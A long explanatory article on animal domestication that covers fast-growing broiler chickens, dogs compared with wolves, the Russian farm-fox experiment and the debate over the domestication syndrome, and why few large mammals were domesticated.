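Denmark's animal welfare minister announced in autumn 2026 that he would seek a ban on the Ross 308 in Denmark and across the EU, after hidden-camera footage showed lame birds at a large producer. An earlier Danish attempt at restrictions failed, and UA.News' *Denmark plans ban on fast-growing Ross 308 chickens* reports that the legal and financial questions remain open. The poultry company Danpo said it would give up fast-growing breeds if the same limits applied to imports. The Dutch government proposed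 its own ban in September, and parliament is considering it. According to Collis, the Dutch ban would take effect in 2040.

The European Commission plans to present new poultry rules on 9 December 2026. The leaked draft would phase out cages over 12 years and end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. The Commission has not announced a ban on any breed. Parliament and the member states would then need another 12 to 18 months to agree on the rules, according to egg producers quoted in Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026). Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști* reports that on 25 November the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must give a new timetable for its overdue promise on cages. A cage ban would not change how fast broilers grow, and most broilers already live on barn floors.

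### How much independence the chicken has lost

Commercial chickens have completely lost control over their reproduction. A few companies own the pedigree flocks and choose the parents, and farmers buy crossbred chicks whose offspring would not reliably match them. Farmers therefore have almost no say in a broiler's genes, though they control the rest of its life. Village hens, a minority of the world's chickens, usually mate with whichever cocks are around.

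Chickens vary in how well they can live without people. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, thousands of feral chickens with mixed domestic and junglefowl ancestry breed without owners, helped by the absence of mongooses. A released flock of broilers would be unlikely to last, because few would stay healthy long enough to raise young. Commercial laying hens might survive longer, but breeders have selected against broodiness, the urge to sit on eggs, because a broody hen stops laying. Most of these hens now need an incubator to hatch their chicks.

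Keepers control chickens' daily lives mainly through walls and feeding schedules, which would work just as well on wild junglefowl. Breeding has also taken away some of the birds' independence. A lame broiler moves little even when unconfined, and a breeding hen can't safely eat as much as she wants. Slower-growing strains regain some physical freedom, although a company still chooses their parents.

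## Dogs compared with wolves

Unlike commercial chickens, most dogs choose their own mates, but they depend on people for food almost everywhere they live. Their closest living relative, the grey wolf, does not need people for food and has become comparatively rare.

Joelene Hughes and David Macdonald estimated in a 2013 review that there were more than 700 million dogs, and the ecologist Matthew Gompper estimated nearly a billion a year later. Researchers get such totals largely by multiplying human populations by the number of dogs per person in local surveys. That ratio differs a lot between towns and the countryside, and few governments count street dogs, so either total could be wrong by a couple of hundred million. The International Union for Conservation of Nature estimates that there are 200,000 to 250,000 wolves. Biologists count wolves fairly well in western Europe and the United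 States, and much less well in Russia and Central Asia.

On these figures, there are between 2,800 and 5,000 dogs for every wolf. Wolves would be more common if people had not killed them across much of their former range, but even with ten times as many wolves, there would be at least 280 dogs for each one.

### How wolves became dogs

The best-known account of dog domestication is the commensal one, in which wolves scavenged near human camps. One difficulty is that Ice Age hunters had no rubbish dumps and hunted the same animals as wolves. Maria Lahtinen and colleagues (2021) offered an answer in *Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters*. People can get only a limited share of their energy from protein, and game is very lean in winter, so hunters who killed enough animals for the fat would have had lean meat left over, which wolves can live on. This makes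 it plausible that people had enough meat to feed wolves, but it isn't evidence that they fed them.

The rival account starts with people taking wolf pups from dens and raising them. Adam Brumm, Mietje Germonpré and Loukas Koungoulos defended it in *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023), using records of Aboriginal Australians who raised wild dingo pups as companions. These records provide a precedent for raising wild pups, but most of the dingoes went back to the bush when they matured. That is a problem for the account because the effects of taming aren't inherited. To become domesticated, hand-raised wolves would have had to stay and breed near the camp for many generations, with the calmer families staying more often. The two accounts are compatible, since people could have taken pups from wolves that already fed nearby.

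Researchers have learned more from ancient DNA about when and where dogs lived than about how they began. Until recently, the oldest clear genetic evidence of dogs was about 10,900 years old. In 2026, geneticists identified dogs among remains from Pınarbaşı in Turkey, about 15,800 years old, and Gough's Cave in England, about 14,300 years old. Team member Greger Larson said in a statement from LMU Munich that the earliest dogs were surprisingly closely related despite living more than 4,000 kilometres apart. The people who kept them belonged to genetically and culturally distinct groups, so the researchers suspect that hunter-gatherers exchanged dogs. Laurent Frantz, who helped lead the work, suggests in SNSB's *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered* that the animals may have been useful as an alarm system.

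A companion study, *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (2026), analysed 216 canid remains, most of them from before farming reached Europe. The new genomes suggest that early European dogs descended mostly from wolves in eastern Eurasia, according to EarthSky. They also showed that a small canid from Belgium, previously mistaken for a dog, was a wolf. It was 13,700 years old, and its bones had traces of human handling. Further east, Shao-Jie Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 73 ancient dog genomes and found that changes in dog ancestry often matched human migrations, so people were already taking their dogs with them when they moved. These genomes cannot show whether the first wolves to live with people came for scraps or were carried home by them.

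### Dogs that nobody keeps

Lord and colleagues report that 76 to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control, which would mean there are between 530 and 830 million such dogs. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) write that about 75% of dogs are not kept as people in Western countries keep them. That figure is similar but covers a different group, which includes many owned village dogs and hunting dogs. Ownership is often loose in any case, and a village dog may sleep at one house, eat at several and wander all day.

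Free-living dogs get by on refuse and handouts, but many of their pups die young. *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Manabi Paul and colleagues, 2016) tracked 364 pups from 95 litters in India and found that only 19% reached breeding age. People caused 63% of the deaths, directly or indirectly, for example through traffic, poisoning or beatings.

A population holds steady if each female that reaches breeding age leaves, on average, two offspring that also reach it. At 19% survival, she needs between ten and eleven pups, or about three litters of the size Paul's team recorded. A dog can have three litters in two years, because most dogs can breed twice a year, while wolves breed once. Luigi Boitani and colleagues tracked a group of feral dogs that avoided people in the mountains of central Italy. Only two of their 40 pups survived to adulthood.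 At that rate, a female would need more than ten litters, and the group lasted only because strays from the villages kept joining it.

Wolf pups generally do better, and about half survive their first year in many populations, though the figure varies widely. They also get much more help. Both parents and often older siblings bring meat to the den and regurgitate it for the pups, and young wolves commonly stay with the pack for a year or more. In *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control*, Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and Range (2015) note that dogs rely less than wolves on group coordination in hunting and rearing pups. A free-living mother dog usually does most of the feeding alone and stops within about three months. Some mothers do get help. Paul and Anindita Bhadra have described Indian dogs, including probable fathers, that guarded and played with pups.

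Access to human rubbish may explain why dogs feed their pups for less time than wolves do. A young wolf has to learn to hunt large prey and would starve if its parents left it at ten weeks. A dog pup of that age can find some food at a rubbish heap, so its mother may leave more descendants by having another litter than by feeding this one for longer. This way of breeding works only as long as people keep supplying rubbish.

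### Trying alone or turning to a person

Dogs have smaller teeth than wolves and smaller brains for their size, but they also gained some abilities. Wolves typically have two copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme, and Erik Axelsson and colleagues (2013) found between four and thirty in dogs. Dogs mature earlier and tolerate strangers and crowded places that would make most wolves flee. They also seem to have lost some of the wolf's willingness to keep working at a problem, and researchers disagree about why.

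Most of the evidence comes from the *unsolvable task*, in which an animal learns to get food out of a container, then the experimenter secretly fixes the container shut and watches how the animal responds. Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues ran the original experiment with nine dogs and nine wolves (*A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, 2003). Caretakers had raised the wolves in their homes from the fourth day of life, with human contact around the clock. Both species learned equally fast to open a bin and to pull meat out of a cage by a rope. When the rope would not move, seven of nine dogs looked round at their owner, compared with two of seven wolves. The bin gave much the same result. Miklósi and colleagues concluded that early domestication had favoured dogs that communicated in a human-like way, starting with looking people in the face.

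In *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) later found the same basic difference but explained it by how long the animals persisted at the task. They tested 15 wolves and 14 dogs raised under the same conditions at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, along with 19 pet dogs and 11 street dogs in India. All 44 dogs and 11 of the 15 wolves looked at a person during the three-minute trial. Three of the other four wolves spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds working on the container. Among the animals that looked, those that gave up sooner looked sooner and for longer, and once the researchers allowed for this, species made no clear difference.

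That result could still mean that dogs stop early because they intend to ask for help. If so, they should try for longer when there is nobody to ask. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* with 20 pets in Austria and 31 free-living dogs in Morocco. The pets faced the task with a stranger in the room, with a life-size cardboard Han Solo, with a plain sheet of cardboard, and alone. They kept trying for about as long in every condition. The free-living dogs, which were tested in fewer conditions, also tried for about as long alone as with a person. Lazzaroni and colleagues infer that dogs give up and then look at whatever stands out most. The test is a good one, but the stranger spent the whole time looking at her phone, so a dog that does ask people for help might not have tried asking her.

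In *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, Rao et al. (2018) tested 17 dogs and 12 wolves, all raised the same way, with no people present. They left a perforated ball full of meat in the animals' home enclosures and, some weeks later, a similar pipe. Every wolf in the analysis worked on both objects, but three of the 17 dogs never tried the ball and five of 15 never tried the pipe. Wolves also persisted longer overall. Rao et al. think this is because the two species get food differently. Wolves fail in at least half their hunts, and in some places in nine out of ten, so a wolf that gave up easily would starve, whereas a scavenging dog does better to leave a bin it can't open and try another.

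Upbringing is the main rival explanation. In an experiment by Monique Udell, eight of ten wolves got into a plastic food box that could be opened, but only one of 20 dogs did, according to Science News' *Dogs flub problem-solving test*. Half of the dogs were pets and half lived in shelters. *When dogs look back* (Udell, 2015) suggests that living with people may inhibit dogs from solving problems on their own. Owners scold dogs for getting into the kitchen bin, for example. Upbringing may explain part of the gap in Udell's experiment, but it can't easily explain the Austrian results, because those dogs and wolves had the same training and keepers.

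Other comparisons point to an inherited difference. Scientific American describes tests of 44 dog and 37 wolf puppies in which the dogs made more eye contact and followed a pointing finger better, although the dogs had spent far less time with people. In *Wolf-like or dog-like?*, 14 of 17 Czechoslovakian wolfdogs, a breed with recent wolf ancestry, never looked at people while the task was solvable, unlike the German shepherds and Labradors.

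It is unclear whether dogs look at people to request something. Riemer, Bonorand and Stolzlechner (2024), in *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, found that 31 of 68 puppies aged six or seven weeks glanced between a fixed cup and a person's face, and that puppies that did so more often also whimpered more. They interpret this as communication, but a frustrated puppy might also whimper and look around without wanting anything in particular from the person. Bräuer and colleagues tested at least 30 hunting dogs and their owners in each of five countries and found that dogs in all five looked at people. The German dogs, which had the most formal training, persisted longer than those in Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that close human supervision always makes a dog give up sooner.

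There is fairly strong evidence that dogs inherit a weaker tendency to persist than wolves, though most of it comes from studies of a few dozen captive wolves, many of them at one Austrian centre. The evidence that dogs are helpless is much weaker, because giving up on a sealed container is sensible and street dogs find enough food every day without people opening containers for them.

### The dingo and a world without people

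Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia more than 3,000 years ago. They hunt kangaroos and smaller prey, breed once a year as wolves do, and live in deserts far from any town. Lord and colleagues treat them as a case of *feralisation*, in which a domestic population evolves until it no longer needs people. Domestic animals can therefore lose their dependence on people, at least over many generations and in a suitable environment.

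Australia was an unusually good place for dogs to return to living in the wild, because it had no wolves or other wild canids to compete with. The first dingoes may also have lost less of their independence than modern street dogs have. Dingoes usually have only two copies of the gene for digesting starch, like wolves, which suggests that their ancestors left before dogs elsewhere had fully adapted to living on farmers' leftovers.

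Researchers disagree about whether the other dogs would survive if people vanished. Lord and colleagues classify dogs as unable to sustain themselves outside human surroundings, and the evidence from the Italian pups supports this. Jessica Pierce and Marc Bekoff argue the opposite in *A Dog's World* (2021). They expect huge losses at first, especially among breeds that can't give birth or breathe properly, and then a recovery by medium-sized dogs that can eat almost anything. Some dogs can certainly switch to wild prey, since feral dogs in the Galápagos lived partly on marine iguanas until people exterminated the dogs.

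Both sides of the debate over whether dogs could survive without people have to extrapolate from places where people are still around. People feed India's street dogs, but they also cause most of the pup deaths. Without those deaths, pup survival would rise from 19% to about 70% if nothing else changed, but the dogs would also lose the refuse they eat. Wolves and coyotes would probably kill or outcompete dogs across much of Eurasia and North America, while dogs would be safer on islands and in places without large predators. Most dogs alive now might die without people, but the species could still survive. If only one in a thousand established itself, there would still be at least 700,000 dogs, about three times the number of wolves today.

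### Pedigree breeding

Pedigree dogs are a minority, but people control their breeding most tightly. A kennel club typically registers a puppy in a breed only if both its parents are already on that breed's register. Most of these registers have been closed, or nearly so, for many generations. Breeders also use popular show winners as sires repeatedly, so the whole breed comes to descend from a few males.

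Federico Calboli and colleagues (2008) examined the British pedigrees of ten breeds. Eight had an effective population size of only 40 to 80, even though some had tens of thousands of living members. Danika Bannasch and colleagues (2021) measured inbreeding from DNA in 227 breeds and found an average of about 0.25, the level expected when a brother and sister whose parents were unrelated have puppies. Inbreeding makes a puppy more likely to inherit the same harmful gene version from both parents. If the breed's register is closed, a breeder may not find a more distantly related mate to reduce this risk.

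Flat-faced breeds such as pugs and bulldogs suffer mainly from the short face that breeders selected for. Their skulls have become shorter, but the soft tissue inside hasn't shrunk to match, so it blocks the airway. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2015) found that the risk of serious breathing trouble rises steeply as the muzzle gets shorter. These dogs also overheat easily, because dogs cool themselves by panting and a blocked airway makes panting less effective.

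Large heads and narrow hips also make birth difficult. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams (2010) surveyed British breeders and found that vets delivered 86% of bulldog litters and 81% of French bulldog litters by caesarean. Breeders book some of these operations in advance as a precaution, so some of the mothers might have given birth without surgery. Even so, Lord and colleagues conclude that breeders have created groups of dogs that rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. These dogs have lost a kind of independence that street dogs still have.

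Pedigree breeding harms some breeds more than others. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) studied records of more than 580,000 British dogs and found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length heads. But purebred dogs as a whole had a slightly longer median lifespan than crossbreeds, at 12.7 years compared with 12.0. Many pedigree dogs evidently have careful owners and no extreme features, and better care may mask some of the harm from inbreeding.

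Buyers still want flat-faced dogs, and the French bulldog became the most commonly registered breed in the United States in 2022. Because people decide which of these dogs breed, they could also reverse the trend toward flat faces within a few generations by mating them with longer-muzzled dogs. Since 2019, enforcement rules in the Netherlands have barred breeding from dogs whose muzzle is less than about a third as long as the rest of the skull.

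## The Russian farm-fox experiment and the effects of breeding for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to select silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for behavior alone, to see whether their appearance would change too. Many domesticated mammals have floppy ears, white patches, curled tails or short faces, which are rare in their wild relatives. Researchers call these traits, together with tameness and a smaller brain, the *domestication syndrome*. Belyaev suspected that breeding the calmest animals produced all of them.

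Dmitry Belyaev lost a post in Moscow in 1948 because he defended genetics against the official doctrine of Trofim Lysenko. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), he spent the 1950s doing genetic research under the guise of animal physiology. Lyudmila Trut worked with him at his institute in Novosibirsk and led the experiment after he died in 1985.

### Thirty-five generations of foxes

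Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most from a fur farm in Estonia. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any friendliness would come from breeding. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The pup took the test once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where it could approach either the person or another pup. The team repeated both tests every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then graded it. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, so the team added an "elite" class for them.

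Elite foxes made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

Strict selection can explain this speed. In the later years, the team typically bred only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. By swapping newborn pups between mothers and transplanting embryos, the researchers estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. With those figures, the breeder's equation implies that average tameness would rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 standard deviations over ten generations, if selection stayed equally strict and genetic variation didn't run short. Even half that change would make the average fox tamer than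 nearly all of the founders.

The institute also kept foxes that it did not select for behavior and, from about 1970, bred another line for aggression towards people. Harvard Gazette (2021) describes all three groups. The aggressive line is a useful comparison because those foxes also lived in cages and underwent strong selection, but in the opposite direction.

Selection for tameness delayed fear in the pups. Ordinary farm-fox pups first show fear at about six weeks, and the tame ones at nine weeks or later. The tame pups also respond to sounds two days earlier, so they have longer to get used to people before unfamiliar things frighten them. Corticosteroids are hormones that the adrenal glands release under stress, and their levels in young foxes normally surge between two and four months of age. The surge came later in the more strongly selected foxes. Adult levels were a little over half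 those of unselected foxes after 12 generations, and had halved again after about 30. *Being a Dog* also reports a weaker adrenal response in the tame foxes, and *Fear and Foxes* describes lower blood levels of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that triggers the release of corticosteroids.

The tame foxes seek out people, and pups in a group snarl at one another over a handler's attention. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all came back. Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. Their return doesn't show this, because a fox that likes people and gets regular meals has good reason to go home even if it can hunt.

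Other instincts seem harder to breed out. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that red junglefowl bred to fear people less were calmer and explored less, but were still strongly motivated to perch and dust-bathe.

### From tameness to floppy ears

The foxes' appearance began to change in the eighth to tenth generations. Patches of fur lost pigment, sometimes leaving a white star on the face, and then floppy ears and rolled tails appeared. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that did not meet properly. Most of these traits were still rare in 1999, appearing in anywhere from a few foxes in a hundred to a few in ten thousand.

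Trut argued that inbreeding could not explain the new traits. By bringing in foxes from commercial farms, the team kept the chance that a pup inherited two copies of a gene version from the same ancestor at 2 to 7%. Some of the traits also needed only one copy of a gene version to appear, so the founders could not have carried them unseen. Belyaev proposed that breeding for calm behavior alters the genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry, and that these genes also affect how the rest of the body develops. Mammals share much of this regulation, so selecting different species for tameness should change them in similar ways.

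In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a more specific link, the *neural crest hypothesis*. Neural crest cells form in the early embryo along the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. They then migrate through the body and turn into many kinds of tissue, including pigment cells, parts of the adrenal glands, and the bones and cartilage of the head (Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider, *The taming of the neural crest*, 2016).

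The proposed explanation starts with people breeding the calmest animals, some of which are calm because they inherited gene versions that slightly reduce the number of neural crest cells or slow their migration. With fewer of these cells, the inner part of the adrenal gland, which releases adrenaline, is smaller or matures later, so the animal reacts less strongly to threats and its fear develops later. The same shortage affects other tissues, so breeding for calmness also changes the animal's appearance, even if nobody selects for it. Pigment cells have to travel furthest to reach places such as the forehead and paws, so those places may stay white. Ears with too little cartilage flop over, and the jaws and teeth end up smaller.

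The neural crest hypothesis involves many genes with small effects. The supposed effect in domestic animals is much milder than that of severe neural crest defects in people, which cause disorders such as Waardenburg syndrome. People with this syndrome can have deafness and a white forelock.

The hypothesis also does not directly explain the tame foxes' low corticosteroid levels, where the fox evidence is strongest. The outer part of the adrenal gland makes corticosteroids and, unlike the inner part, does not come from neural crest cells. Any effect of neural crest cells on corticosteroid levels would therefore have to be indirect, perhaps through the pituitary.

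### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes in Belyaev's experiment back to fur farms in eastern Canada, though popular accounts often claim that he turned wild foxes into domestic ones in ten generations. Wild foxes mostly would not breed in captivity, and females that did often ate their young. On Prince Edward Island, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton got their first breeding pair in 1883 by using large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding a farm fox in his arms, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Genetic tests on 24 foxes from the experiment found only Canadian maternal lineages.

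Fur farmers had therefore bred these foxes for more than 60 years before Belyaev began selecting them for tameness, and several of the famous traits had already appeared. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the domestication syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness starts, is more common in the selected population, and is more common in the tamer animals within that population. They found no species in which the evidence met all three conditions.

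| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Ears that stand up late | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The figures for ears in the tame and unselected foxes are so close that they hardly support a link with tameness. The gap is large for white patches and curled tails, and Canadian ancestry can't explain it, because the unselected foxes had the same ancestors. Lord and colleagues suggest that such gaps may be due to chance. Few foxes founded each population, and in a small group a gene version can become common even if it gives no advantage. Breeding several separate lines for tameness would show whether white patches spread every time, but the famous results come from a single tame line. The evidence for the change in behavior is stronger. When Belyaev selected rats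 that had lived near people, their behavior changed significantly within 13 generations.

In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) summarise the criticism and the replies from the experiment's defenders. Zeder argued that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot count against its existence, because we should expect those signs if fur farming had already begun to domesticate the foxes. Dominic Wright and colleagues objected that the three conditions leave out relevant evidence because they are based on the assumption that tameness and shared genes cause the syndrome.

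Both replies are fair, but they support the existence of the syndrome better than they support Belyaev's explanation of it. Traits present before 1959 can't have originated in his experiment. The Canadian history weakens the popular story more than it weakens Trut's own account, however, because she had stated in 1999 that the founders came from fur farms and that some of the traits occurred in commercial foxes, at no more than a tenth of the frequency in the experimental foxes.

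### Do the same traits recur?

Lord and colleagues compared ten published lists of traits of the domestication syndrome and found no trait on all ten. Coat colour was on eight, and brain size and jaw length were each on seven. Many of the traits also occur only in modern breeds, so they reflect recent fashions in breeding. Domestic cats as a whole, for instance, have the same skull shape as African wildcats. Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues found that only dogs and foxes show a large set of the predicted traits.

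Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, still think that a core syndrome of tameness and changes in colour, body and brain exists, but they doubt that a single mechanism explains it. When geneticists first crossed chickens to map domestication traits, several traits seemed to depend on the same stretch of DNA. After more generations of crossing, chickens inherited these traits separately, because different genes lying close together caused them. Neighbouring genes usually pass to a chick together, so two unrelated traits can spread as if one gene controlled both.

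Supporters of the neural crest hypothesis point to signs of selection in the relevant genes. In *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, Rubio and Summers (2022) compared 15 mammals they classed as domesticated with related wild species. Ten of 11 neural crest genes had more sites with signs of favourable selection in the domesticated lineages, compared with three of 11 control genes.

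This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the wild species are distant relatives of the domestic ones. The pig was paired with a peccary, the guinea pig with a capybara and the dog with the African wild dog. The pig's ancestors separated from the peccary's tens of millions of years ago, so most of the genetic differences between them must be far older than farming. Johnsson and colleagues add that neural crest genes usually have other functions too. Selection on such a gene doesn't show that it was selected for its effect on the neural crest.

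The skull provides another test, since some of its bones form from neural crest cells and others do not. Wilson, Balcarcel and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication*, measured 539 skulls from six pairs of wild and domestic mammals. As they had predicted, skull shape varied more in the domestic animals. If domestication had disturbed the neural crest, the bones that form from it should also have varied more independently of one another, but they did not.

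### Disrupted reproduction

Gleeson and Wilson accept that domesticated animals tend to change in similar ways, but they think this happens because captivity disrupts reproduction in similar ways. Males no longer have to fight for mates, so horns, large teeth and heavy skulls become much less useful. Females have fewer males to choose from, which weakens selection for showy colours and calls. Regular food and protection from predators allow females to breed more often and in more seasons. Captivity also puts mothers under severe stress, and those that cope with it leave more young. In their view, it is a coincidence that neural crest cells help to form many of the affected parts.

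Gleeson and Wilson's best example is an experiment that Helen Dean King and Henry Donaldson began with wild rats more than a century ago. Only six of 20 wild females bred in captivity, and most neglected or destroyed their litters. The researchers gave some pups to tame albino foster mothers to keep the colony going, but never selected the rats for tameness. Over 25 generations the rats lost their fear of people and became more fertile than wild ones. Piebald, hooded and albino coats appeared, as did a short-tailed mutation. Gleeson and Wilson also note that the foxes bred for aggression had some of the same traits as the tame ones, which is hard to explain if tameness caused them.

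Captivity selected for calm mothers among the rats, just as Belyaev selected for calm foxes, because a rat too frightened to raise her pups leaves no descendants. The rats therefore don't show that tameness is irrelevant. The aggressive foxes are better evidence against the idea that selection for tameness is necessary, though they descend from the same Canadian stock and may have inherited the traits from it. A weakness of the account based on reproduction is that it involves so many kinds of selection, with effects that differ by sex and species, that almost any pattern of traits could fit it.

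### Smaller brains

Researchers usually estimate brain size from the skull. They fill the braincase with beads and pour the beads into a measuring cylinder. Allowing for body size is harder. Suppose a wild ancestor weighed 50 kilograms and had a 150-gram brain, and its domestic descendant weighs 100 kilograms and has a 170-gram brain. The brain has grown, but it has fallen from 0.3% of body weight to 0.17%. Zoologists therefore compare it with the brain they would expect in an animal of that weight:

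expected brain = 150 g × (100 ÷ 50)^b

The exponent b describes how steeply brain size rises with body size. Among adults of one species it is often around 0.25, which gives an expected brain weight of 178 grams and a reduction of about 5%. With an exponent of 0.6, closer to the value for comparisons between species, the same two animals give an expected weight of 227 grams and a reduction of 25%.

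Most domesticated mammals and birds have smaller brains than their ancestors by these methods. Johnsson and colleagues give a range from 7% in pigeons to 35% in turkeys. For cattle, Ana Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) found a reduction of about 26% compared with the aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor. Fighting bulls had larger brains for their size than dairy cattle, which fits the idea that selection for docility affects brain size. László Zsolt Garamszegi and colleagues (2023) put the average wolf's brain at 131 cubic centimetres and a similar-weight dog's at about 100, or 24% less. But breeds less closely related to wolves had relatively larger brains than ancient breeds, so dogs' brains haven't simply kept shrinking. Raffaela Lesch and colleagues (2022) confirmed that domestic cats have smaller braincases than wildcats. Older estimates put the difference from European wildcats at roughly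 a quarter.

The tame foxes' brains had not shrunk, though these foxes should have been the clearest case of domestication reducing brain size. Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes for *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021). Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected ones, and some changes in the front of the brain were similar in both lines. Strong selection on behavior, in either direction, may have enlarged these regions, though chance differences between small populations could also have contributed.

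Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, added the comparison with wild foxes that earlier work lacked. They measured 53 skulls of tame and unselected foxes from the experiment and 20 of wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada. Relative to skull size, the wild foxes' braincases were about 7% larger than those of either farmed group, while the tame and unselected foxes did not differ. Any shrinkage therefore seems to have happened on the fur farms, before Belyaev's selection. Unintended selection for calmness, a small number of founders or something else about captivity could have caused it, but skull measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

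Reductions in brain size can also reverse. Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues (2023) found that farmed American mink had smaller braincases than wild ones, but that mink descended from fur-farm escapees in Poland had regained almost all of the lost size within about 50 generations.

A smaller brain doesn't by itself show that an animal is less intelligent, partly because brains don't shrink evenly. *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* found that laboratory rats' brains were smaller mainly in parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, including areas that process sights and sounds or control movement. An animal in a safe cage may need less of that tissue, which uses a lot of energy, without being worse at learning. Volume is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues (2017) counted about as many neurons in a brown bear's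 cortex as in a cat's, although the bear's brain is many times larger. Dogs had about twice as many as either.

Behavioral tests are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Dogs give up sooner than wolves when trying to open a sealed container, but they are better at following a pointing finger. The fur-animal welfare report concludes that domestication has changed animals' cognitive abilities only slightly. That is a broad claim, given how few wild and domestic pairs researchers have tested under the same conditions.

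### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Some anthropologists think that humans went through a similar change without anyone breeding them for it. Modern people have smaller faces and lighter brow ridges than earlier humans, and are less prone to sudden violence within their groups than chimpanzees. According to the *self-domestication hypothesis*, aggressive individuals left fewer descendants, and smaller faces came as a side effect, as they supposedly did in tame animals. Wrangham suggests that language allowed weaker members of a group to plan the killing of a violent man in secret. Others emphasise spears and arrows, which let a small man kill a large one from a distance.

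Timing is a problem for both proposals. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that Neanderthals may also have had language and throwing weapons, but they kept heavy faces. Human faces also kept getting lighter long after these inventions, in some cases within the last 12,000 years. McCall thinks population density and mating customs changed how fiercely men competed for partners.

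Rubio and Summers cite some genetic support from work on *BAZ1B*, a gene that affects neural crest cells and the shape of the face, and whose targets differ between modern and archaic humans. But this argument depends on the disputed link between tameness and the neural crest. The fox skulls also suggest that bones are a poor guide to temperament, since tame and aggressive foxes have much the same skull. *Human Social Evolution* offers a different explanation, in which our ancestors became better at controlling their emotions rather than simply becoming tamer. Fossils would look the same whether people restrained the urge to hit someone or never felt it.

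## Horses, zebras and why so few species were domesticated

Breeders made foxes tame within a few decades, yet people domesticated very few large animals in the preceding ten thousand years. *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), by the geographer Jared Diamond, lists 148 species of wild land mammals that eat plants, at least in part, and weigh more than about 45 kilograms. People had domesticated only 14 of them before the twentieth century. Cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses spread across most of the world, while the other nine, such as the yak and the llama, mostly stayed in one region. Thirteen of the 14 came from Eurasia and North Africa, which had 72 of the 148 species. The Americas had 24, but only the llama was domesticated there. Sub-Saharan Africa had 51, and none were domesticated.

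### Conditions for domestication

The English scientist Francis Galton proposed an explanation in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1865). He collected travellers' reports of hunting peoples who kept wild animals as pets, including moose in northern Canada that followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and young monkeys in the Amazon that women suckled. Galton reasoned that people had captured every promising species many thousands of times, so the ones that remained wild must have lacked some quality needed for domestication.

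An early printing of the paper lists eight conditions for domestication, including that the animals be abundant and that the local people hunt. The 1883 reprint, *Domestication of Animals*, reduces the list to six. The animal must be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend. Galton meant by love of comfort that the animal finds life in the wild more distressing than life with people. He estimated that a South African antelope runs for its life every day or two, and thought that only an animal that disliked such excitement would return to its captors after a beating. Easy tending mostly meant living in herds, because a herder who sees one ox in a forest knows that the others are close by.

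Diamond's list also has six conditions, but it leaves out usefulness and says more about biology.

| Condition | Animals that fail it, according to Diamond |
|---|---|
| Diet that people can supply cheaply | Large carnivores |
| Fast growth | Elephants and gorillas, which take about 15 years to mature |
| Breeding in captivity | Cheetahs and vicuñas |
| Mild temper | Grizzly bears, African buffalo and zebras |
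| No tendency to panic | Gazelles, which batter themselves against fences |
| Herds with a ranking that people can take over | Most deer and antelopes |

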